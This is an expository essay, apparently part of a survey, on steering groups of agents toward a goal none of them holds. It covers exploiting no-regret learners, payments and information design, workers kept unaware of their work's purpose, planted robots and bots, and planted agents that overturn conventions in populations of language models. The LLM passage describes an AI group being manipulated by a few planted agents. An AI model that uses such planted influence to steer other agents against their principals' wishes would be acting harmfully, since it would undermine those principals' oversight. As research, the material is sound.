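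An optimiser that can also charge the agents can do more. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller who offers a buyer one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in another quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

The buyer is a "mean-based" learner. It keeps a separate record for each of the three values and nearly always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far. Several popular algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually favours actions that have done well. In every round the buyer can bid 1 or stay out. For the first 600 rounds, the seller gives the item away if the buyer bids 1. After that, the seller charges the full price of 1.

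| Value of the item | Rounds | Gain while it is free | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 600 | 75 | Keeps buying at a loss until round 800, when the gain is gone |
| 0.5 | 300 | 75 | Keeps buying at a loss until round 1,200, when the gain is gone |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | Keeps buying and breaks even |

The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300. With a more elaborate schedule, a seller could get close to 600, the entire value of the items. The seller doesn't need to adjust the schedule to the buyer's behaviour, and the same schedule works however the buyer's values are distributed.

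The buyer looks foolish only to someone who knows the schedule. Braverman and colleagues point out that a learner in the middle of the game cannot know whether high prices are the new norm or a temporary anomaly. The buyer also has no regret in the technical sense, since neither staying out nor bidding 1 throughout would have done better at any of the three values.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to games in general. It compares the optimiser's result with its Stackelberg value, the payoff it could get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose its best response. Under mild assumptions, an optimiser can get at least about this much per round against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, it can get strictly more in some games.

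A learner can protect itself by also keeping its swap regret low, which means checking, for each action, whether a different one would have done better in the rounds where it chose that action. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can't beat its Stackelberg value in the long run against such a learner. Nor can it if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reports that any ordinary no-regret algorithm can be converted into one with low swap regret, so this protection is easy to get.

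It would not have helped the buyer in the example. Replacing all the bids of 1 at a given value with staying out would never have raised the buyer's total, so the buyer had no swap regret either. But the buyer failed to compare its behaviour across values. At a value of 0.5, it would have done better to copy its own behaviour at 0.25 and stop buying after round 800, gaining 50 instead of nothing. Braverman and colleagues construct a learner that makes this comparison too, and prove that the seller's best strategy against it is essentially the ordinary fixed price.

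How far an optimiser can exploit agents therefore depends on how they learn. Steering them with payments, as Zhang and colleagues do, is more robust. The payments make the target action the agent's best one, so they work on any learner with low ordinary regret, which includes every learner with low swap regret.

### When the agents' rewards are unknown

The mediator in these results knows what every outcome is worth to every agent, which is unrealistic when the agents are people or other companies' software. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mediator can learn these values through its payments.

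The mediator can learn how much an agent prefers one action to another by repeatedly lowering the payment for whatever the agent chooses and raising the others, keeping the total the same. The agent keeps moving towards the better deal, and over time the average payments cancel out the differences between its own rewards. If action A is worth 0.7 to the agent and action B 0.3, the average payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the mediator can infer that the agent prefers A by 0.4. It can't learn the absolute values, but it doesn't need them, since only the differences affect what the agent does. Raising the payment for one action until the agent starts choosing it is simpler but can mislead the mediator, because a learner with a long record of good results from another action may stick with that action well after it has become less profitable.

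With several agents, the mediator studies one at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of possible combinations of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations.

Once the mediator knows the rewards, it looks for the outcome worth most to it after payments. Unlike the mediator in the earlier work, it may keep paying indefinitely if the result is worth the money. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that it gets within about T^(−1/4) of the best such outcome. They also prove that some no-regret learners prevent any mediator from doing better in the long run, even one that knew the rewards from the start.

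What counts as best can be surprising. Take a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma that values the sum of the two players' payoffs:

| Outcome | Sum of payoffs | Payments needed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The mediator does best by paying one player 0.2 to cooperate while the other defects. This small payment is enough because the cooperator would get only 0.2 by defecting, and the defector needs no payment. As in the bar problem, an objective that counts only the total can favour a very unequal result.

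Payments seem essential for learning unknown rewards. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an optimiser that can influence the learner only through its own moves in the game. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the paper shows that such an optimiser can't work out the learner's rewards unless it knows the details of the learning algorithm or the game has a convenient structure.

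*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) deals with very large populations, in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour. The mediator estimates the agents' unknown rewards and uses payments to offset them. Over T rounds, the total cost and the total shortfall both grow at about T^(5/6), so their averages per round shrink at about T^(−1/6). According to the paper, there may be cheaper ways to offset the agents' rewards.

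*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) considers a mediator that both lacks knowledge of the agents' rewards and sees only their moves. The mediator offers an agent an extra payment for one action over a batch of rounds. The payment roughly covers what the agent gives up by choosing that action if the agent chooses it at least three quarters of the time, and is too small if the agent chooses it at most a quarter of the time. Repeated tests narrow down the amount. The mediator uses about T^(3/4) of the T rounds for these tests, or 1,000 out of 10,000, and steers with recommendations and payments in the rest. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average payment shrinks at the rate T^(−1/8) and the shortfall from the best equilibrium at T^(−1/4).

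They tried the method in 20 runs of a stag hunt much like the one above. The players learned almost immediately to follow the mediator's recommendations, but the recommendations took much longer to settle on Stag because the mediator was still working out which outcome was best. In ten runs of a simplified poker game, the payments and both kinds of error fell over 50,000 rounds of steering.

The guarantee holds only if the agents treat each batch of tests as a new game. Every batch comes with a new label that the agents can see, and they must learn separately under each label so that experience from earlier batches doesn't distort the results. An agent that keeps a single running record wouldn't meet this condition, and Yorulmaz and Başar name relaxing it as an important direction for future work. The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the size of the game, because the mediator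 has to consider every combination of complete strategies.

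## Controlling what each agent knows

A central optimiser that can't pay its agents or rewrite their rules may still be able to control what they learn. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. The study of the third is called information design. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes a designer who can't change outcomes or force anyone to act, and only commits in advance to a rule for what each agent will be told. In the earlier methods, the agents' unawareness was mostly a side effect, but information design depends on it, because a designer has little influence over agents who already know everything it knows.

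### Persuading a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much one person can influence another's decision through information alone. In its example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. Both know that 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the full result of the investigation honestly, but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question.

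With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it. The verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had no evidence and acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

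A designer can just recommend actions, because any message leads the agent to some action and the designer may as well name it. The recommendation must satisfy a condition called obedience, which means that no other action looks better to the agent given the recommendation and whatever else the agent knows. Bergemann and Morris point out that this condition restricts the designer more when agents know more beforehand. With several agents, the designer must also choose between public and private messages. A public message suits a designer who wants everyone to do the same thing, while a navigation app meant to spread cars over several roads does better to advise each driver privately.

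### Getting someone to try the untested option

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) describes the best-known scheme for steering a sequence of people. People arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between A and B. A pays a fixed amount between −1 and 5, and B a fixed amount between −5 and 5. Every value in each range is equally likely, so the expected payoff is 2 for A and 0 for B. Each person wants the highest payoff for themselves. The planner wants a high average payoff across everyone, so it wants somebody to try B early. Everyone knows the two ranges and the planner's rule, but only the planner sees the results.

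The first person takes A. If the second person sees the result, they try B only if A's reward was below 0, which has a probability of 1/6. Otherwise they take A too, and so does everyone after them, because nobody learns anything new. In about 21% of all cases, B is better and no one finds out. Hiding all results is worse, because everyone then takes A.

Suppose instead that the second person receives only a recommendation, and the planner recommends B whenever A paid at most 1. This happens with probability 1/3, twice as high as before. A person told to take B can infer only that A paid between −1 and 1, which averages 0. B also pays 0 on average, so the person loses nothing by obeying, and a cut-off slightly below 1 would make obeying strictly better. If the recommendation is A, the person can infer that A paid between 1 and 5, so obeying is clearly right.

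The extra testing happens when A's reward is between 0 and 1. A person who knew that A's reward had been 0.8 would stay with A. But people get the same recommendation after that result as after a negative one, so they can't tell which occurred.

The planner can go further with the third person, who may hear "take B" for either of two reasons. The second person may have tried B and found it better than A, or A may have paid a little more than 1 and nobody has tried B yet. The chance of the first makes up for the risk of the second, up to a point. Weighted by its probability, the first is worth 0.422 to the third person. If the planner also recommends B when A paid between 1 and c, the expected loss is (c² − 1)/12. The two are equal when c is 2.46. Repeating the calculation for later people gives:

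| Person | First to try B if A paid | Chance that somebody has now tried B |
|---|---|---|
| Second | up to 1 | 33% |
| Third | 1 to 2.46 | 58% |
| Fourth | 2.46 to 3.57 | 76% |
| Fifth | 3.57 to 4.45 | 91% |
| Sixth | more than 4.45 | 100% |

Kremer and colleagues give a cut-off of 3.23 for the third person and have the fourth test all the remaining values. In their calculation, they overlook that B turns out better only half the times the second person tries it.

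From the seventh person on, everyone gets the better option. The number of people needed for testing doesn't depend on how many come later, so the average loss per person approaches zero as the line gets longer. In a short line, the planner should not test B when A's reward is high enough. If A's reward is 4.9, a person sent to B loses 4.9 on average, and each later person gains an average of only 0.0005, so the test is worthwhile only if at least about 9,800 people follow.

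The planner does better still if people don't know their place in line. In a line of 1,000 whose second member always tests B, someone who is told to take B and doesn't know their position can be almost certain that B has already proved better. Kremer and colleagues show that a planner facing such people can do as well as one that could give orders. They also note that people then have a reason to put effort into learning their position.

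This works only if A might have yielded less than B's average. If A's range were 1 to 5, everyone would know that A was the better choice, and no recommendation could get anyone to try B.

The people in this model can know the planner's objective without causing problems. They don't hold it themselves, since each cares only about their own payoff. But they must not know the results so far, which are the state of the whole. Similarly, the TERMES robots had a map of the finished building but didn't know how much of it had been built.

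The navigation company Waze faces the same problem in practice. Kremer and colleagues cite its president, who admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. The company has to limit how often it does this, or drivers will stop using the app.

### When people compare notes

Slivkins (2024) argues in *Exploration and Persuasion* that such schemes are feasible because the planner collects information from many agents and so knows more than any one of them. The schemes can fail when agents share what they know. For example, if the first person tells the second that A gave a reward of 0.8, the second will ignore a recommendation to take B.

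In *Economic Recommendation Systems*, Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015) show that the scheme fails even with a much smaller leak, in which people see only what the person before them chose and not the payoff. A third person who saw the second take A knows that A's payoff was more than 1. If the planner then recommends B, B must be untested, so the third person refuses. Nobody tries B unless A's payoff was at most 1, and in about 13% of cases everyone stays with the worse option.

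Bahar and colleagues designed a slower scheme that can work despite some visibility. In its basic form, the planner prepares a series of testers, 25 in the example above, and assigns each a narrow range of payoffs from A. The planner tells the first tester to take B if A paid less than 0 or between 0 and 1, the second if A paid less than 0 or between 1 and √2, the third if A paid less than 0 or between √2 and √3, and so on up to 5. In each case A's average payoff is exactly 0, so the tester has no reason to disobey, and the advice doesn't depend on what other testers found. The scheme is wasteful because, if A paid less than 0, all 25 testers go to B even if the first found it to be worse.

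They prove that a version of this scheme works in a social network of N people if at most N^β of them can see more than N^α others, where 2α + β is less than 1. In a network of a million people, for example, this means roughly that fewer than 1,000 can see the choices of more than about 32 others. The limit is tight because in some networks right at the boundary, including one in which everyone sees everyone, no scheme that people would willingly follow comes close to the best outcome.

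Outside information, such as a traffic report on the radio or a friend's opinion of a restaurant, can do the same damage. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two options. A yields between 0 and 1, and B yields 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing. Each person has an even chance of privately seeing all the earlier results. If A yielded 0.7, an informed person won't try B, which is worth 0.4 on average. If the planner knew who was informed, it could leave those people alone and test B on the others. Because it can't tell them apart, A is the only recommendation everyone would accept, and the planner never learns about B.

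Chakarov and colleagues prove that the planner can still succeed in this example by sending messages other than plain recommendations. The planner then relies only on people avoiding options that are clearly worse given what they know, and no longer tries to predict what each person will do. In some other cases with outside information, no messages are enough.

An optimiser can also withhold too much information. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (2025) finds that drivers given no information try uncertain routes too often, while drivers given all of it try them too rarely. It proposes showing a driver the latest expected travel times only when the driver would otherwise not choose the route that is best overall.

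### Uranium, old books and drone images

During the Second World War, thousands of people in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worked on enriching uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them did not know that this was the purpose of their work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Y-12 Plant* describes a factory with over 22,000 employees and 1,152 calutrons, machines that sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. Atoms of uranium-235, the kind needed for the bomb, are lighter and follow a tighter curve than the rest, so a pocket in the right place can collect them.

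Many of the operators were young women just out of high school, who watched meters and adjusted knobs to keep the readings in range. One of them, Gladys Owens, remembered a boss saying that managers could train them but "cannot tell you what you are doing", according to the National Park Service's *Y-12 Pilot Plant (Building 9731)*. According to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, Ruth Huddleston, then 19, was at her panel in August 1945 when her supervisor announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

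The operators beat physicists with doctorates in a week-long production test. Lantero (2018), in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"*, explains that the scientists kept fiddling with the dials and trying to work out what had gone wrong, while the operators called a supervisor. Ernest Lawrence, who invented the calutron, said his men had been experimenting with ways to improve it. The result is weak evidence that ignorance improves work, because the operators were also trained in a fixed routine, and physicists ordered to leave the dials alone might have done as well.

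The operators' ignorance was also incomplete, because they knew that the work was vital to the war. Owens's boss had added, "if our enemies beat us to it, God have mercy on us!" Many presumably wanted to win the war, so they could share the bomb's purpose without knowing what they were helping to make.

reCAPTCHA put a much larger group to work. Websites use a CAPTCHA, typically a distorted piece of text to type out, to check that a visitor is human. von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), replaced the usual random characters with words from scanned books and newspapers that text-recognition software had failed to read. Each visitor saw two words. The system already knew one of them, the control word, and used it to decide whether to let the visitor in. If the visitor typed it correctly, the system recorded the answer to the other word as a plausible guess.

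Each human guess counted as one vote and each guess by the software as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people were enough if they agreed with each other and with one of the two programs, and about 68% of words needed only two people. On a sample of 24,080 words from old issues of the New York Times, the system got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for standard software. In its first year, the system spread to over 40,000 websites, where people solved more than 1.2 billion of these puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words. Matching the rate it had reached by then would have taken more than 1,500 professional typists.

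Yong (2008) says in *Using our powers for good* that most of these people were completely unaware that they were transcribing books. The system only needed visitors not to know which word was the control, because otherwise they could have typed nonsense for the other one and still got in. It didn't need to hide the purpose of the work, and von Ahn and colleagues report that some users accepted the puzzles more readily because they knew it.

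A third, less innocent case involves Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2019 the news site The Intercept reported that crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments, had labelled images for the project. Google had the contract and obtained the labels through a company called Figure Eight. The workers saw the images and instructions for marking objects in them, but didn't know who the client was.

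### Would they have done it anyway?

In all three cases, people contributed to a result that wasn't their goal because the same actions would get them something they wanted: a wage, access to a website, or victory in the war. The planner therefore didn't need to give them new goals. It's less clear how much their ignorance helped the planner. Calutron operators could have turned the same knobs if they had known about the bomb, which was kept from them because of the danger of spies. Visitors who knew about the old books typed the words anyway. But in Kremer's scheme, a person who learns that A paid 0.8 will refuse to try B.

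The drone images may belong with Kremer's scheme. Thousands of Google's own employees signed a protest letter when they found out about Project Maven in 2018, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Some of the crowd workers might have refused too, but people can't refuse military work they don't recognise, and neither can a language model that sees only one piece of a task.

Unlike neurons, the calutron operators could have understood the goal of the whole, so keeping it from them took constant effort. Lantero describes heavy censorship of letters and says operators noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs. Even so, one operator with some training in chemistry worked out that the product must be near the bottom of the periodic table. Steering that relies on hiding a goal from people who could understand it can fail through a single conversation,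 a risk that doesn't arise with hidden unit B from the earlier example.

### Use without consent

One moral objection is that such a planner uses people for a purpose they never agreed to. Someone who would have refused to help build a bomb, or to train software for military drones, never gets the chance. Huddleston was glad at the time that the war would end and her boyfriend would come home. Decades later, she said her part in so many deaths still bothered her if she thought about it too much, although she believed more people would have died without the bomb.

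One reply is that any division of labour leaves workers unaware of some uses of their work. A steelworker doesn't know whether a particular beam will end up in a hospital or a missile factory, and a society in which everyone had to approve every use of their work would produce very little. This is a good answer to the claim that people must know everything their work contributes to, but a poor defence of Oak Ridge. The steelworker can ask where the beams go, and the employer usually has no interest in hiding the answer, whereas an operator at Oak Ridge could lose her job for asking. The reply also fails where the planner hides the purpose because people would object to it.

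By this standard, reCAPTCHA does fairly well, since its purpose was public and most people would probably have approved. But it later also had users identify images, which helped build a database for machine learning, according to a Harvard website. Users who were happy to help digitise old newspapers had not necessarily agreed to help train AI.

People can consent to being kept ignorant if they agree beforehand to what they won't be told. *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (2024) notes that medical researchers have to disclose information about a trial to meet the standards for informed consent. Patients in a blinded trial don't know which treatment they are getting, but they know that this information is being withheld and why. Similarly, people in Kremer's line could accept the planner's rule before learning their place, because it gives them a better average payoff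 than full disclosure would. A labelling company could also ask its workers whether they are willing to do military work without naming the client.

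## Steering groups whose members cannot be reprogrammed

An optimiser can steer a group of cockroaches by changing which members belong to it, even though cockroaches can't accept payments or follow recommendations and nobody can rewrite their rules. The optimiser can add a few members that it controls. A slower method, which works for anything that reproduces, is to breed each new generation of groups only from the groups with the best results.

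### Robots among cockroaches

In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) put either 16 cockroaches, or 12 cockroaches and four robots, into a round arena one metre across. The arena had two shelters made of plastic discs covered in red film, each with room for the whole group. The robots had about twice the area of a cockroach and didn't look like one, but the researchers wrapped them in paper that carried the scent of male cockroaches. On average, a cockroach stayed in contact with another cockroach for 9.5 seconds, with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds and with an unscented robot for 2.5 seconds.

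Cockroaches usually end up together under one shelter, although none of them leads or compares the two. Each wanders until it comes across a shelter, and the more company it finds there, the longer it stays. The researchers measured how often cockroaches left a shelter:

| Cockroaches under the shelter | Chance that one leaves in a given second | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 15 seconds |
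| 2 | 0.041 | 24 seconds |
| 3 | 0.017 | 59 seconds |
| 4 | 0.008 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 0.003 | 5½ minutes |

Their model approximates this with the formula

Q = θ / (1 + 4193 · ((x + r)/30)²),

where Q is the chance of leaving, x and r are the numbers of cockroaches and robots under the shelter, and 30 is the number of cockroaches it can hold. θ depends on the light, and is 0.544 for a lighter shelter and 0.44 for a darker one. Darkness therefore makes a cockroach about a fifth less likely to leave, whereas a third cockroach joining two others more than halves the chance. A shelter that gets ahead early tends to keep its lead, so the darker one usually wins but not always.

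The robots followed the same kind of rule, with values that made them prefer the lighter shelter. By these values, a lone robot stays there for almost two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for a lone cockroach. Robots also found shelters more than three times as fast as cockroaches did. This probably helped four robots influence 12 cockroaches, because a cockroach that wandered into the lighter shelter was more likely to find others there.

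Without robots, the group settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and chose the lighter one in 27% of those. With robots, it chose the lighter one 61% of the time. In the other 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots to the darker shelter. The 27% represents only six trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Simulations of the model closely matched the result with robots, at 60%, but without robots they gave 11% instead of 27%.

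A person could also influence the choice by placing a scented robot under one shelter and leaving it there. When the researchers did this, at least 80% of the cockroaches joined it in about two thirds of the trials. Nobody had to place the moving robots, but the group could still settle elsewhere if enough cockroaches did.

The overall objective was for the whole group to rest under the lighter shelter. No cockroach held this goal, and each preferred the darker shelter. The robots came closer to holding the goal, because their builders had made them prefer the lighter shelter, but each robot's preference was only about where it rested. A robot resting there alone would have satisfied its preference even if the group was somewhere else.

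### Bots that make a few mistakes

People can get stuck with a bad result even when they all want a better one. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring game. Each of the 20 players in a network chose green, orange or purple, and the group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, and a faster solution earned everyone a larger bonus.

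Sensible local choices can leave a group stuck. Suppose four players in a row have only two colours to choose from, and currently have green, orange, orange and green. The two in the middle clash, but if either switches, that player will clash with the neighbour at the end instead. If the second player switches to green anyway, the first can switch to orange, which solves the puzzle.

In most of the games, three bots took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour that was least common among its neighbours, unless it already had it. Some bots instead picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones. These are some of the results:

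| Bots | Games solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 232.4 seconds |
| Most neighbours, never random | 12 of 20 | 170.6 seconds |
| Most neighbours, 10% random | 17 of 20 | 103.1 seconds |
| Most neighbours, 30% random | 10 of 20 | 298.1 seconds |
| Fewest neighbours, 10% random | 13 of 20 | 159.3 seconds |
| Fewest neighbours, 30% random | 14 of 20 | 70.6 seconds |

Only the well-connected bots with 10% randomness did significantly better than people alone. The bots in the last row had an even lower median time, but they left six games unsolved, and the difference from people alone could be chance. One success among nine kinds of bot could also be partly luck, but the result became stronger when Shirado and Christakis adjusted for the difficulty of the networks, which had from 6 to 13,824 solutions.

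They also fixed three well-connected players at colours taken from a known solution. Groups then solved 18 of 20 games, with a median time of 133.1 seconds. This did not differ significantly from the result with the 10% bots, which had no information beyond their neighbours' colours.

The successful bots changed how people played with one another. People near the centre of the network became more willing to choose a colour that temporarily made things worse, while people at the edge became less willing. Dead ends then did not last as long, even between people with no link to a bot. But people were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved. In another version, described in the paper's supplementary information, players knew which of their neighbours were bots. They took longer, 153.4 seconds, but the difference was not significant.

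The people in this experiment shared the overall goal, since their bonus depended on it, and lacked only knowledge of the state of the whole. The bots followed a rule about their neighbours' colours, with a level of randomness chosen by the researchers, and had neither the goal nor that knowledge.

Planted members can also change who deals with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), by the same two researchers, reports an experiment in which 1,024 people played a game where they could contribute to a common good. Bots with only local knowledge intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, whereas it usually declines in such games.

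### One agent in 48

Language models can settle on a shared convention without being told that they belong to a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five games but didn't mention a population or how the program chose its partner.

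Every population came to use a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the older Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. In a test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, because of how they responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Each extra M then made M more likely to succeed in later games, until the whole population used it.

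Ashery and colleagues conclude that tests of single models can miss biases that appear in groups. A test that asks a model for a letter once can miss them, but the researchers found the cause by giving a single model different histories, so a more thorough test of individual agents could have detected it.

The researchers then planted agents that always used the other letter in populations that had already agreed on one. The share of planted agents needed to convert everyone else varied enormously:

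- With Llama 3, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker convention, or about one agent in a population of 48.
- With Llama 2, overturning a convention could take as many as 67%, which is no longer a minority.
- Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention without any planted agents.

Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for language models depend on the model and the letters, so a designer can't assume a standard threshold. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, which makes these figures a poor guide to current models.

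This is the clearest example so far of steering agents toward a goal that none of them held. The experimenters wanted the population to adopt a particular letter. The ordinary agents sought only their own points and had no information about the population, and the planted agents just repeated a letter.

In these experiments, planted members moved groups to results that similar groups sometimes reached without them. Cockroaches occasionally chose the lighter shelter by themselves, groups made up only of people solved two thirds of their puzzles, and either letter could serve as a convention. Cheap payments are similarly limited, since they can only move agents from one equilibrium to another. An optimiser would probably need different members to reach a result that the current ones would never settle on.

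### Breeding cages of hens

Farmers often keep laying hens in shared cages, where the birds can injure and kill one another. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs doesn't necessarily help, because a hen may do well at the expense of her cage-mates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, started in 1982, in which Muir addressed this by judging each cage as a whole. Each cage held hens with the same father, and Muir either kept the entire family for breeding or rejected it.

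| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival within the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival roughly doubled, while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens caged alone, 9.1% of which died. No unselected hens were kept in shared cages, so the fall in mortality from 68% compares generations of the selected line. Changes in conditions could explain part of that fall, but they are unlikely to explain most of it because it was so large.

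A hen's chance of having offspring depended on her cage's results, so she gained nothing by harming her cagemates. Wolpert and Tumer's private rewards prevent harmful competition in a similar way, but they work by changing what an agent learns during its life. Muir taught the hens nothing and changed their behaviour over generations by choosing which ones bred. No hen held or represented the goal of a productive cage.

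### What the next group inherits

Selecting groups works only if the offspring of a good group form a good group too. Breeders predict the effect of selection with the equation

R = h²S,

where S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, h² is the fraction of this advantage that their offspring inherit, and R is the improvement in the next generation. Suppose cages average 100 eggs per hen and the selected cages average 140, so that S is 40. If the next cages inherit a quarter of the advantage, they will average 110. If they inherit none of it, because the good cages merely had better food or a lucky mix of birds, they will average 100 however strict the breeder is.

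Putting relatives together helps because it makes the genetic differences between cages larger. If V is the genetic variance among individual hens, the variance among the averages of cages with n hens is

V · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

where r is the relatedness of the hens in a cage. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments, gives the size of Muir's cages as nine birds. For nine unrelated hens the variance is V/9. For nine half-sisters, with r = ¼, it is V/3, so the breeder has three times as much to select from. The cage's result is also better evidence about each hen, since her cage-mates share many of her genes.

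*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports that body weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in groups of relatives. In random groups it rose by 0.13 grams, which could have been chance. Relatedness was not the only difference between the two treatments, because the selection formula gave weight to the performance of a bird's companions only in the groups of relatives.

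Kinship isn't always necessary, though. The review also describes randomly formed groups of flour beetles, where selecting whole groups raised or lowered population size but selecting individuals did not.

### Breeding soil

An optimiser can apply the same method to a community of thousands of species without knowing what any of them does. In *Artificial ecosystem selection*, Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000) grew thale cress, a small plant, in containers of soil and weighed the plants after 35 days. They selected containers by plant weight and used their soil to grow the next set from fresh seeds, so any inherited improvement had to come from the soil and the organisms in it. The researchers concluded that some of the variation between ecosystems was heritable.

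Later evidence is less encouraging. According to *Artificial Selection on Microbiomes To Breed Microbiomes That Confer Salt Tolerance*, Swenson's method didn't improve plant growth consistently, and the average gain was only about 10%. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments that selected microbial communities for various traits. On average, selected communities scored about 28% higher than randomly chosen ones, but the uncertainty ranged from 7% lower to 76% higher. Most of the average gain came from one experiment that selected for the ability to break down a fungicide, where selected communities scored about nine times as high as randomly chosen ones. Without that experiment, the average gain was 9%, just short of statistical significance.

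One reason for failure is that some researchers mix the best communities together before dividing them into new containers. The new communities then start out much the same, so the next round of selection has few differences to choose between. Yu and colleagues found that selection worked better when communities weren't mixed and when there were more of them to choose from. The fungicide experiment had 92 communities and didn't mix them.

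Another reason is that microbes compete inside each container. They can go through many generations before the researcher makes the next selection, and the fastest growers take over in that time whether or not they help the plant. Suppose a helpful strain makes up half of a community but multiplies 10% less per generation than its rival. After 20 generations its share falls to about 11%, so the container passes on little of what made it successful. With Muir's hens, the breeder selected in every generation, which left no such interval.

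Chance differences in growing conditions can also hide what a community has inherited. *Multi-Generation Ecosystem Selection of Rhizosphere Microbial Communities Associated with Plant Genotype* describes eight generations of selection for heavier or lighter thale cress. The plants responded, but their weight varied widely from one generation to the next, and it varied similarly in sterile soil with no added microbes. The number of microbial species fell during the early generations, which leaves less variety for later selection.

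Researchers have responded by trying to make inheritance more reliable. The salt-tolerance project collected microbes from right beside the roots, where the plant has the most influence over them, and tried to make these the first to colonise the next seedlings.

The microbes are unaware in every sense used here. They have no information about the weight of the plant, and the researcher needs none about them. *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* presents not needing to know the properties of each species as an advantage, because it is so difficult to predict how a chosen combination of species will behave. However, the researcher has to build and test many whole communities to learn anything. Automated searches over designs for teams of language models also have to test many whole teams, although a program can copy a successful design exactly, which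 nobody can do with a soil community.

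## Teams of language models

A language model works from text, so an optimiser can steer a team of models by choosing what each one reads, without retraining any of them. Most teams have an orchestrator, a model or program that splits a task, hands the pieces to other models (sub-agents) and combines their results.

### How a team divides a task

Suppose a user asks for a table of every metro system in Europe, with its opening year and length. The orchestrator might create one sub-agent for each country. It instructs the sub-agent for Spain to find that country's metro systems. The sub-agent reads dozens of web pages and returns a few lines, which the orchestrator adds to the table. This sub-agent never receives the table, and it has no information about the sub-agent working on Italy unless the orchestrator provides it.

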